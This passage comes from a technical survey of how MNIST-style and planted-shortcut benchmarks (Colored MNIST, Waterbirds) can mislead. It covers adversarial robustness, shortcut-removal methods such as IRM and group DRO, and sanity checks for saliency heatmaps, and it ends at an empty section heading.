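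At p = 16, a change from 0.50 to 0.51 in the original photograph becomes a change from 0.50 to 0.81, about ten times the attacker's limit of 8/255. The limit is the same as before but much stricter relative to the contrasts in the picture, so the result doesn't show that the networks had become better at recognizing cats and lorries. This supports the main point of Ding and colleagues, that a robust accuracy means little apart from the pixel values of its dataset. Even brightening or darkening the photographs, as a different camera setting might, changed the robust accuracy considerably.

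They also compared two datasets that people often treat as harder versions of MNIST. The first, Fashion-MNIST, has greyscale pictures of clothing in MNIST's format, and the second keeps only the outlines of the clothing.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, clean images | Adversarial training, clean images | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
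| Outlines of Fashion-MNIST | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

The outlines are harder to classify but much easier to defend, presumably because they are pure black and white. Someone who replaces MNIST with a harder dataset could therefore still overestimate how well adversarial training works.

The threshold explanation does not fully settle why pixel values matter so much. Ding and colleagues considered whether images near the corners of the permitted range leave the attacker less room, since no pixel can go below 0 or above 1. They removed that restriction, and the differences between versions remained. They then tested the effect of distance between classes by reducing the contrast of unblurred digits until their classes were as close together as those of the blurred ones. Robustness still differed, so distance alone can't explain it. For the lightest blur in this comparison, the network kept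 91.3% of its predictions under attack on the blurred digits, 94.6% on the original digits with reduced contrast, and 98.6% on the black-and-white digits with reduced contrast.

Rounding can explain at least the last figure, because reducing the contrast moved the black and white pixels to about 0.09 and 0.91, which are both still more than 0.3 away from 0.5. Ding and colleagues did not give a definite explanation. More training data doesn't seem to help with the blurred digits, as robust accuracy on the MNIST versions stopped improving at about 27,000 training images.

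They also report results from a certification method, which doesn't depend on the strength of any attack. It calculates an upper limit on how many test images any permitted perturbation could make a network misclassify. On black-and-white MNIST, the limit was 3.0% of the test images. The same method could guarantee only 37.7% on the original MNIST, and did worse still on CIFAR-10. The grey edges of the strokes, about a tenth of the pixels, account for the difference between the two MNIST results.

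### Attacks with other size limits

Thresholding pixel values should be of little use against an attacker who changes a few pixels by a lot. Under an L2 limit of 1.5, an attacker can raise nine black pixels to 0.5, because 9 × 0.5² = 1.5². Under an L0 limit of 12, an attacker can turn twelve black pixels white. Thresholding doesn't undo either change.

In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) attacked several models under all three limits. They used many attacks and counted an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every one. Some of the attacks use only the network's outputs and don't need the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

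| Model | Clean digits | L∞ limit 0.3 | L2 limit 1.5 | L0 limit 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| The same with rounding | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.9% | 22% | 53% | 34% |
| Adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| Generative model | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Generative model with rounding | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

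The adversarially trained network did best under L∞, the limit it was trained for, and worst under L0. For half of the digits, changing four pixels or fewer fooled it, compared with nine for the ordinary network. Schott and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to L∞. It also assigned high probabilities to images of noise in which a person sees no digit.

The L2 result contradicts the original paper, in which Mądry and colleagues reported quite good accuracy even at an L2 limit of 4.5. They used PGD, which follows the gradient. A threshold makes the gradient zero for most pixels, so PGD may miss a damaging change that is close by. An attack that used only the network's predictions fooled it with a median L2 change of just 1.4, so the accuracy reported earlier seems to be due mainly to PGD's weakness against this network.

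For their generative model, Schott and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the ten digits to produce images of that digit from a short list of numbers. To classify a new image, the model searches for the numbers that make each network's output match the image as closely as possible, with a penalty for unusual combinations. It then chooses the digit whose network gives the best match.

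This gives some protection by construction. Leaving out the penalty, suppose the closest 4 that the model can produce is at L2 distance 3 from the image, and the closest 9 is at distance 5. A perturbation of L2 length ε changes each distance by at most ε, so the 4 remains closer whenever 3 + ε < 5 − ε, which means ε must be below 1. Using a fuller version of this argument, Schott and colleagues calculated the L2 distance within which no perturbation can change the model's answer. It averaged 0.69 over the test set, assuming that the search finds the best match. Their strongest attacks needed a median L2 distance of 2.3 to change the answer.

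The argument has little bearing on L∞ attacks, since changing every pixel by 0.3 gives an L2 distance of 8.4, and the model without rounding scored only 8% under that limit. Attackers also can't easily calculate gradients for this kind of model, which may have raised its scores in the other columns. Schott and colleagues acknowledge this and designed an attack specifically for their model. The biggest problem, as in MNIST research generally, is that there is little sign the model's success carries over to other datasets. It is a better solution for MNIST than thresholding, but in a preliminary test on CIFAR-10 it got only 54% of the photographs right without any attack.

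### When the digit itself has changed

Robust accuracy treats the original label as correct for every image within the perturbation limit. This is reasonable if the perturbation is too small to change how a person would label the image, but the limits used on MNIST may be too large for that.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance* uses rounding to show the problem.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a simple MNIST classifier that rounds its input and so resists L∞ changes up to about 0.5. It then presents pairs of images that people label differently but that become identical after rounding. The classifier confidently gives both images in each pair the same label.

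Adding strokes of brightness 0.45 to the left side of a white 3 on a black background can close its two loops. A person would probably then see an 8 drawn in two shades. A classifier that first rounds each pixel to black or white removes the strokes and outputs "3". At a limit of 0.45, robust accuracy counts "3" as correct and would count "8" as an error, so a classifier that matched human judgment would score lower on such images than one that removed the strokes.

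At 0.3 the case is less clear, because the added strokes would be fainter. The paper tested what people see in a human study, using 100 random test images altered under L0 and L∞ limits. Schott and colleagues similarly would call MNIST solved only when a model reaches 99% accuracy and the perturbations that fool it produce images that a person could also assign to either digit. Many of the perturbations that fooled their generative model produced such ambiguous images, while those that fooled the adversarially trained network were visible but made little sense as digits.

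### Binarized networks and the number of thresholds

Weightless neural networks use thresholds to convert their input to bits, then look up patterns of bits in memory, which takes less computation than multiplying by weights. The network stores the patterns that occurred in training for each digit and predicts the digit with the most matches. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) examines how the conversion to bits affects robustness.

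The number of thresholds per pixel could vary without changes to the rest of the network. With thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, for example, a pixel value of 0.7 is above the first three and becomes 1110. The table shows how many MNIST pixels a change of up to 0.15 could affect, and how often a search for a damaging perturbation with an L2 limit of 3 left an image misclassified.

| Thresholds per pixel | Pixels that a change of 0.15 can affect | Images misclassified after the search |
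|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 62.0% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 75.5% |
| 4 | 10.3% | 90.0% |
| 6 | 100% | 95.0% |

The jump to 100% comes from the black background. Coutinho and colleagues found that 81% of the pixels in the MNIST test set are exactly 0. With six evenly spaced thresholds, the lowest is at 1/7, or 0.143, so a change of 0.15 can push even a completely black pixel across it. The extra shades made the network easier to fool and barely improved clean accuracy, which stayed at about 95%.

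In the search, even one threshold failed on most of the first 200 test digits. The L2 limit of 3 is generous, though, because it allows 36 black pixels to change to 0.5. A single threshold did much better against L∞ perturbations of 0.15 designed on an imitation of the network. Depending on the attack, 4% to 9% of the perturbations that fooled the imitation also fooled the real network. With six thresholds, 24% to 40% did.

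The position of the thresholds can matter more than their number. One of the networks normally places them according to the average and spread of each pixel in the training images, which can crowd them together. For a pixel with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05, four thresholds fall between 0.76 and 0.84, so a change from 0.75 to 0.85 crosses them all. Randomly adding or subtracting 0.1 at each pixel cut this network's accuracy from 95.2% to 10.1%, no better than guessing. With evenly spaced thresholds, it scored 94.3% on the same kind of noise. It had been the most accurate of the three networks on clean digits, so its MNIST score did not reveal this weakness.

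Coutinho and colleagues also give a guarantee for the simplest of their networks. If an attacker can alter at most q of the stored-pattern lookups, the correct digit loses at most q matches and a rival gains at most q, so the attacker cannot change a correct answer that leads by more than 2q matches. For example, if the correct digit leads by 40 matches to 30 and the attacker can alter at most four lookups, the worst result is 36 to 34.

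They also tested networks of this type on three datasets of computer-network traffic, where the task is to detect intrusions. Random changes of up to 0.3 per feature lowered the average accuracy of the simplest type by about 24 percentage points. This average includes networks with badly spaced thresholds and networks with up to 32 thresholds per feature, so it can't be compared directly with the MNIST results. The altered data also may not correspond to traffic that anyone could send. Still, network traffic has no black background to protect it, and a designer who chose the number of thresholds on MNIST would have no reason to expect the same number to work on traffic data.

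## Colored MNIST and Waterbirds as tests of shortcut learning

Researchers made Colored MNIST and Waterbirds by deliberately adding a shortcut to MNIST and CUB. The shortcut is the colour of the digit in Colored MNIST and the scenery behind the bird in Waterbirds. Models trained in the ordinary way perform badly on both once the shortcut stops working, and several methods recover most of the lost performance. On less artificial data, the same methods range from very helpful to useless, and the best method on Waterbirds can be one of the worst on other datasets.

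### A colour that predicts the label better than the digit

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built Colored MNIST from the ordinary digits in three steps:

1. Give digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with a probability of 25%.
3. Colour the digit to match its final label (green for 0, red for 1) with a fixed probability, and otherwise give it the other colour.

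The colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test set. Arjovsky and colleagues call each set an environment.

Because of the flipped labels, a classifier that identified every digit correctly would still predict the label only 75% of the time. Colour predicts the label for 85% of the images in the two training sets combined. Colour and shape indicate different labels in about 325 of every 1,000 training images, and colour is right in about 212 of those. A classifier trained to minimise training errors should therefore always follow colour, even if it can read the digit. Following colour gives the right label for only 10% of the test set.

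A network trained in the ordinary way came close to this, scoring 87.4% on the training images and 17.1% on the test images. Its training score is above 85%, so it had probably also memorized some of the flipped labels.

### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses the fact that colour is more reliable in one training environment than in the other, while shape is equally reliable in both. It looks for features on top of which the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. That is hard to compute exactly, so Arjovsky and colleagues used an approximation:

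min over Φ of Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Φ is the network, which outputs a single number, positive for label 1 and negative for label 0. Rₑ is its average loss in environment e. The second term, weighted by λ, is a penalty that grows if multiplying all outputs by some number w other than 1 would reduce the loss in one of the environments.

If the network responds only to colour, the output that minimizes the usual loss is the logarithm of the odds, which is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first environment and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second. The best single value for the pooled images is 1.73. Multiplying it by 0.80 would reduce the loss in the first environment, and multiplying it by 1.27 would reduce the loss in the second, so the penalty is above zero in both. If the network responds only to shape, the best output is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both environments and the penalty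 is zero. With a large enough λ, relying on shape therefore gives a lower total of loss and penalty, even though it causes more training errors.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

Removing the colour from the images works better than IRM and is much simpler, but it requires someone to know that colour is the shortcut. Because IRM needs only the division into environments, Arjovsky and colleagues included colour removal as a reference rather than a competitor.

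IRM's success also depends on the details of the test. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reversed the roles of colour and digit, so that colour was the stable feature, and found that the approximation failed most clearly in that version. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested IRM on a different coloured MNIST, with two colours per label, and found that it did no better than ordinary training under either of two definitions of the environments. If the labels had no colours in common, colour predicted the label perfectly in every environment, so IRM's criterion did not exclude colour. Training on greyscale images worked perfectly on this dataset too.

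### Choosing the settings without the test images

IRM has several settings to choose, including λ. According to *Fishr* (2021), the Colored MNIST result used settings from a random search over 50 trials, with a λ of about 91,257. The obvious criterion for choosing settings, accuracy on images held out from the training environments, favours the shortcut, because a network that uses colour scores up to 85% on those images and one that uses shape scores at most 75%.

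*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measured how much the selection criterion matters. Both researchers had worked on the original IRM paper. Using their test suite, DomainBed, they ran each method with 20 random hyperparameter settings and picked the best in three different ways.

| Images used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
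| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

These are averages over three experiments, each testing on a different environment, so they can't be compared directly with the 17.1% and 66.9% above. In two of them, the environment with reversed colours is one of the two training sets, so colour is right only about half the time across the two, and ordinary training learns the shape. A method that reached 75% in those two experiments and 10% in the third would average 53.3%. The 51.8% in the first row therefore suggests that IRM followed the colour in the third experiment, just as ordinary training did.

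IRM has a clear advantage only in the last row, where the results depend on having labelled images from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider that a valid way to benchmark a method, since the goal is to prepare for images nobody has yet.

### Birds pasted onto land and water

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of CUB photographs along their labelled outlines and pasting them onto backgrounds from Places, a collection of scene photographs. They grouped the 200 species into waterbirds, which are seabirds and waterfowl such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, and landbirds, which are all the others. The backgrounds are either water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests).

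In the training set, 95% of the birds of each class appear against the matching background. This gives four groups of very different sizes:

| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

In the test set and the validation set, which researchers use to choose settings, half the birds of each class are on land and half on water. This lets them measure accuracy on the rare groups with some precision. Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so a classifier that got all of them wrong and everything else right would have an average accuracy of 98.8% and a worst-group accuracy (its accuracy on the group where it does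 worst) of zero.

### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues' method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

min over θ of max over g of E_g[ L(θ, x, y) ]

E_g is the average over the training images in group g. The objective resembles that of adversarial training, except that the maximum is over four groups rather than all small changes to an image. In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with a high loss, and trains on the weighted images.

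A large network can undermine this objective by memorizing all 4,795 training images. The loss is then close to zero in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the maximum can hardly go lower. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented the network from fitting the training images perfectly, either by strongly penalizing large parameters or by stopping after one pass through the data.

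| Setup | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, trained to the end | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Best settings from a wider search | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |

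Limiting memorization helps group DRO but makes ordinary training much worse on the rare group, because a network that can't fit every training image makes its errors on the images that contribute least to the average loss. The wider search also included an adjustment that adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n training images, because small groups are easier to overfit. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the landbirds on land.

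Drawing images from the four groups equally often gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the max in the formula. Group DRO's 3.4-point advantage is about two standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. Its advantage over equal sampling was larger on MultiNLI (77.7% versus 64.8%), a set of sentence pairs in which negation words are a shortcut.

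Both methods require a group label for every training image. They also benefit from a validation set in which the shortcut doesn't work. Sagawa and colleagues warn that good settings would be harder to choose with a validation set split off from a skewed training set.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that fails on waterbirds in a forest may never have learned what a waterbird looks like, or may have learned this but given the forest more weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) distinguished these possibilities by testing networks on the same birds against a plain grey background.

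| Training images with the matching background | Worst group, land and water scenes | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network that had never trained on a bird against the wrong background could recognize the birds once the background was gone. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the trained network, discarded its last layer and trained a new one on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. They took these images from the validation set. This takes very little computation, and the training images need no group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on four datasets:

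| Dataset and shortcut | Ordinary training | Group DRO | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA: hair colour in photographs of celebrities (gender) | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (negation words) | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments: toxic online comments (mentions of a religion, race or other group) | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

On Waterbirds, retraining one layer worked as well as the specialized training method. Ordinary training already provides good enough features, so Waterbirds is a weak test of whether a method helps a network learn better ones. Many of these features may come from the network's earlier training on ImageNet, which includes many birds.

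The last layer isn't always the main problem. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to shortcuts. Kirichenko and colleagues also found a limit when they tried to make an ImageNet network classify objects by shape instead of texture. When shape and texture conflicted, the original network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Training a new last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

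### Land birds with the waterbird label

Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) reported in *MaskTune* that some land birds in Waterbirds are labeled "waterbird" because of similar species names, and they released a corrected version. For instance, a search for "tern" also matches "western" and "eastern", and CUB includes land birds such as the western meadowlark, western wood pewee and eastern towhee.

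If all three had the wrong label, they would contribute about 90 mislabeled test images, half of them on land. The margin of error that Sagawa and colleagues report implies about 650 test images in the group of waterbirds on land, so roughly 7% of that group would actually be land birds. A classifier that judged every bird correctly would then score about 93% on the group, close to the best results above. A network could score higher only by learning the wrong labels from the training images, which is possible because they apply to whole species.

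CUB's own labelling errors probably matter less. If someone mistook one tern for another, the bird is still a waterbird. But *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) counted 133 test photographs that show a species outside CUB's 200, and some of those could be wrongly labelled as waterbirds or landbirds.

### Results on less artificial data

DomainBed also includes datasets in which the environments differ for less contrived reasons. PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, Terra Incognita has pictures from wildlife cameras in different places, and DomainNet has pictures in several styles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks in all. These are the results with settings chosen on the training environments:

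| Dataset | Ordinary training | IRM | Group DRO | Best of the nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.4% | 84.1% | 86.0% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 47.9% | 47.0% | 49.3% |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 35.7% | 33.7% | 41.8% |
| Average of all seven datasets | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever way the researchers chose the settings. Their version of ordinary training also outperformed the best published results on four datasets, which they attribute to a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning. Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from weak baselines.

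This is strong evidence that IRM does not generally help, but weaker evidence against group DRO. DomainBed treats each whole environment, such as all cartoons, as a group and tests on a new environment. Group DRO was designed for groups that already occur in the training data, and it did much better when used that way on CelebA and CivilComments.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of benchmarks based on shifts that occur in real use, includes CivilComments. All the specialized methods that Kirichenko and colleagues list for CivilComments have a worst-group accuracy between 68.9% and 70.1%. This is a large improvement on 55.6%, but the methods still mislabel about 30% of the comments in the worst group, and they perform almost equally well.

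A larger comparison suggests that success depends on the dataset. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data, with more than 10,000 trained models. The methods improved subgroup accuracy for some types of shift but not others, and raising worst-group accuracy could worsen other important measures.

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compares how methods ranked on different datasets in those published results. Retraining the last layer was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in varied contexts. Across methods, scores on these two datasets were negatively correlated. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly, and Bell and colleagues found similar disagreements within WILDS. When they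 ran the methods themselves, LISA came first on Waterbirds instead, so the ranking isn't stable even on a single dataset. The methods that did consistently well across datasets were group DRO and mostly simple methods that give rare groups or classes more weight.

### Why a planted shortcut is easier to remove

Colored MNIST and Waterbirds each have one intended shortcut. Real data can have many, and a network that can't use one may use another. Each added yes-or-no shortcut also doubles the number of groups, so two classes form four groups with one shortcut and 64 with five. Sagawa and colleagues tried 64 groups on CelebA, replacing gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and adding four irrelevant ones. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, lower than the 86.7% reached with the right groups but still far above the 37.8% from ordinary training.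 But CelebA has 162,770 training images. Split into 64 groups, the Waterbirds training set would average 75 images per group, and many groups could be empty.

The researchers also know the shortcut in advance. They use that knowledge to define the group labels, balance the validation set and sometimes design the method itself. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) trains a detector to separate each bird from its background, using 287 images that a person marked by hand in a little over four hours. This takes little work if the background is the problem. But it wouldn't reveal that a medical classifier relies on a metal token in the X-ray, an example Kirichenko and colleagues cite, unless someone already suspected the token.

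Finally, the shortcut can be separated from the object. A digit's colour can change without altering its shape, and a bird's outline separates its pixels from the background. This separation seems to carry over to the network's output. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for a Waterbirds image is approximately the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If a gull adds 2 to the waterbird score and a forest subtracts 3, the total is −1 and the classifier labels the image "landbird". Halving the weight of the background gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the label is correct. A new last layer can make that kind of correction, but this is harder if the shortcut is part of the object, as texture is.

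The planted tests also vary the rare groups only narrowly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species made up the minority group in Waterbirds between training and testing. Worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most existing methods, and one that had slightly outperformed the paper's own method on the original dataset fell by about 34.7%. On a similarly altered Colored MNIST, LISA and last-layer retraining both got much worse. The paper's own method held up, though it was designed for this type of change. A high worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds may therefore apply only to the mix of species in its 56 training images of waterbirds on land.

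### The case for a controlled test

Because Waterbirds images are artificial, a researcher can change the background alone, set its correlation with the label to 50%, 95% or 100%, or replace it with grey, which a test on paintings does not allow. Experiments of this kind showed that the network had learned features of the birds all along, which would have been hard to discover with photographs from the wild.

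Bell and colleagues also give a statistical defence. They measured how much a shortcut contributes to the difficulty of a dataset by comparing two networks on the worst group, one trained normally and one trained with extra weight on rare groups:

K = log( probability of the correct labels under the reweighted network / the same probability under the ordinary network )

A high K means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 0.80 for Colored MNIST and −0.47 for NICO++. Bell and colleagues reasoned that a valid benchmark should rank methods much as other benchmarks with a similar K do. By this standard Waterbirds tied for best with Citybirds, a copy of it that uses urban and rural scenes. Including the copy probably raised Waterbirds' score, since two datasets made in the same way should agree. But the low K of NICO++ suggests that shortcuts aren't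 the main difficulty there, so a method that removes them can fail on NICO++ without contradicting its success on Waterbirds.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly point out that Colored MNIST is the only dataset in DomainBed where the relation between image and label changes from one environment to another. In the others, mainly the look of the images changes, which is a different problem from the one colour poses for IRM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call synthetic datasets helpful tools but would prefer more realistic tasks, such as medical images from different hospitals.

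The control is weaker for models that never trained on the planted data. *SpurLens* (2025) asked several openly available vision-language models whether Waterbirds pictures contained a waterbird. All of them showed a significant gap between pictures with and without the helpful background, which *SpurLens* interprets as a sign of shortcuts learned elsewhere. It also warns that the pasted pictures may confuse the models because they look unlike ordinary photographs.

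## Heatmap explanations of digit and bird classifiers

Methods that remove a shortcut mostly work when someone already knows what the shortcut is. Heatmaps might help find one. If a bird classifier relies on water, the heatmap should highlight the water, and a person can then see the problem. This works only if the heatmap depends on what the classifier has learned. MNIST is a poor place to check that because each image contains only a digit, so a heatmap that merely copies the image looks like a good explanation.

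### The gradient, and the gradient times the input

Let S(x) be the score a network gives to one class for image x. The simplest heatmap assigns to pixel i the gradient

∂S/∂xᵢ

which is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets brighter. If raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, the gradient is 3. Gradient maps of deep networks tend to look like scattered noise, and many methods produce a cleaner picture by multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value:

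xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value makes sense for a linear classifier with S(x) = w·x, because the gradient is w for every image and wᵢxᵢ is exactly what pixel i adds to the score. Integrated gradients, a popular refinement, averages the gradient over versions of the image between a baseline (usually all black) and the image itself, then multiplies the average by the image's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, that difference is again the pixel's value.

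The product is zero at MNIST's many black pixels, whatever the network has learned, so the heatmap can highlight only the digit. A 3×3 image of a 1, with a white centre column and black sides, shows this effect. Models A and B are linear classifiers that output "1" if the score is positive.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, top row | −2, 3, −2 | 4, −2, 1 |
| Gradient, middle row | −2, 3, −2 | −3, 3, 5 |
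| Gradient, bottom row | −2, 3, −2 | 2, −4, −1 |
| Gradient times input, top row | 0, 3, 0 | 0, −2, 0 |
| Gradient times input, middle row | 0, 3, 0 | 0, 3, 0 |
| Gradient times input, bottom row | 0, 3, 0 | 0, −4, 0 |
| Score | 9 | −3 |

Model A detects vertical strokes. Model B has arbitrary weights and misclassifies the image. If we ignore signs, as many heatmaps do, the two models' gradient maps have a correlation of only 0.12, but their gradient-times-input maps have a correlation of 0.95, and both show a neat vertical stroke. If we keep the signs, the correlation between the gradient-times-input maps is −0.27, so a heatmap with different colours for positive and negative values would reveal the difference.

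A black pixel can also matter to the classifier. The gap at the top of an open 4 distinguishes it from a 9, so a good classifier should rely on that gap being empty. The gradient can be large there, but the product of gradient and pixel value is zero because the program stores black as 0. If it stored black as −1, an equivalent classifier would give the same answers, but its heatmap would cover the background too.

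### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heatmaps of this kind, also called saliency maps, depend on the model at all. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the second, they trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on test images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

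The tests used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet, and measured similarity partly by rank correlation, which compares how two heatmaps rank the pixels. The gradient map and Grad-CAM both changed substantially in both tests. Grad-CAM adds up the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their effect on the class score, to give a coarse heatmap. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it passes the gradient back through the network, barely changed when the parameters were randomized.

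Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input behaved like the products in the 3×3 example. The rank correlation between signed maps dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the maps stayed similar when signs were ignored. A person could still make out the shape of a junco, a small songbird, after several blocks of an ImageNet network were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues found that the input's effect was especially prominent on MNIST because the background pixels are zero. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) finds that, for an MNIST image of the digit zero, most methods gave very similar heatmaps for the properly trained network and the one trained on random labels.

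The junco shows that a black background isn't the only cause. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also multiplied ImageNet photographs by random numbers in place of gradients, without using a network. The products stayed similar even when the random numbers changed drastically, so a method that multiplies the gradient by the input may mostly return the input when the gradient is noisy.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier or training data. The output closely resembled some of the heatmaps, especially those from guided backpropagation. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in a heatmap may take it as evidence that the network relied on the bird.

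They explained part of the resemblance with a very small network, which applies one 3×3 filter w everywhere, replaces negative results with zero and adds up the rest. Its gradient at pixel (i, j) is

Σ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ · wₖₗ, summed over k and l from −1 to 1

where a is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 where it is negative. In an area of uniform brightness, a is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and so does the gradient. Even a random filter can therefore produce a map that shows edges. Whether the same holds for deep networks is less certain, and Adebayo and colleagues only suggest it.

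These tests are easy to pass. A method that scrambled the network's parameters into random noise would explain nothing, but it would pass both tests because different parameters would give different noise.

### Does the method fail, or the task?

A heatmap might look the same for a trained and an untrained network because both networks should highlight the same thing. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an untrained network can respond to the digit because the image contains nothing else, and that the digit also seems to be what the trained network's heatmap should highlight. In that case, we can learn little about the heatmap method from the similarity between the maps.

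They express this as a problem of confounding. The task determines both what the trained model learns and which images the researcher uses for the comparison. Their corrected measure averages over the tasks t that could have produced image x:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [E(x; Mₜ) − E(x; M′)] · P(t given x)

Here E is the heatmap, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is an untrained one. Suppose two tasks are equally likely, and the trained and untrained networks' heatmaps differ at some pixel by 0 on the first task and by 0.6 on the second. The average difference is 0.3, so the method depends on the model, but someone who tested only the first task might conclude that it doesn't.

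Yona and Greenfeld deleted half of the digit in a random half of the MNIST images and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones. On whole digits, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and untrained networks. In a second experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each image. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition, both to 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient each highlighted the object that the network had to name. Both methods also highlighted the relevant half of paired ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso next to a baboon, although the network used there was only about 77% accurate.

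This is a good objection to rejecting guided backpropagation outright. It is less reassuring for someone who has only an ordinary digit classifier, who still can't tell from the heatmap whether the classifier has learned anything. The evidence also consists mainly of example pictures, and it addresses random parameters more directly than random labels. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that once both methods pass, the tests give no reason to prefer either one. That seems right to me, and it seems to weaken the tests more than the heatmaps.

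### Deletion scores and the choice of a replacement value

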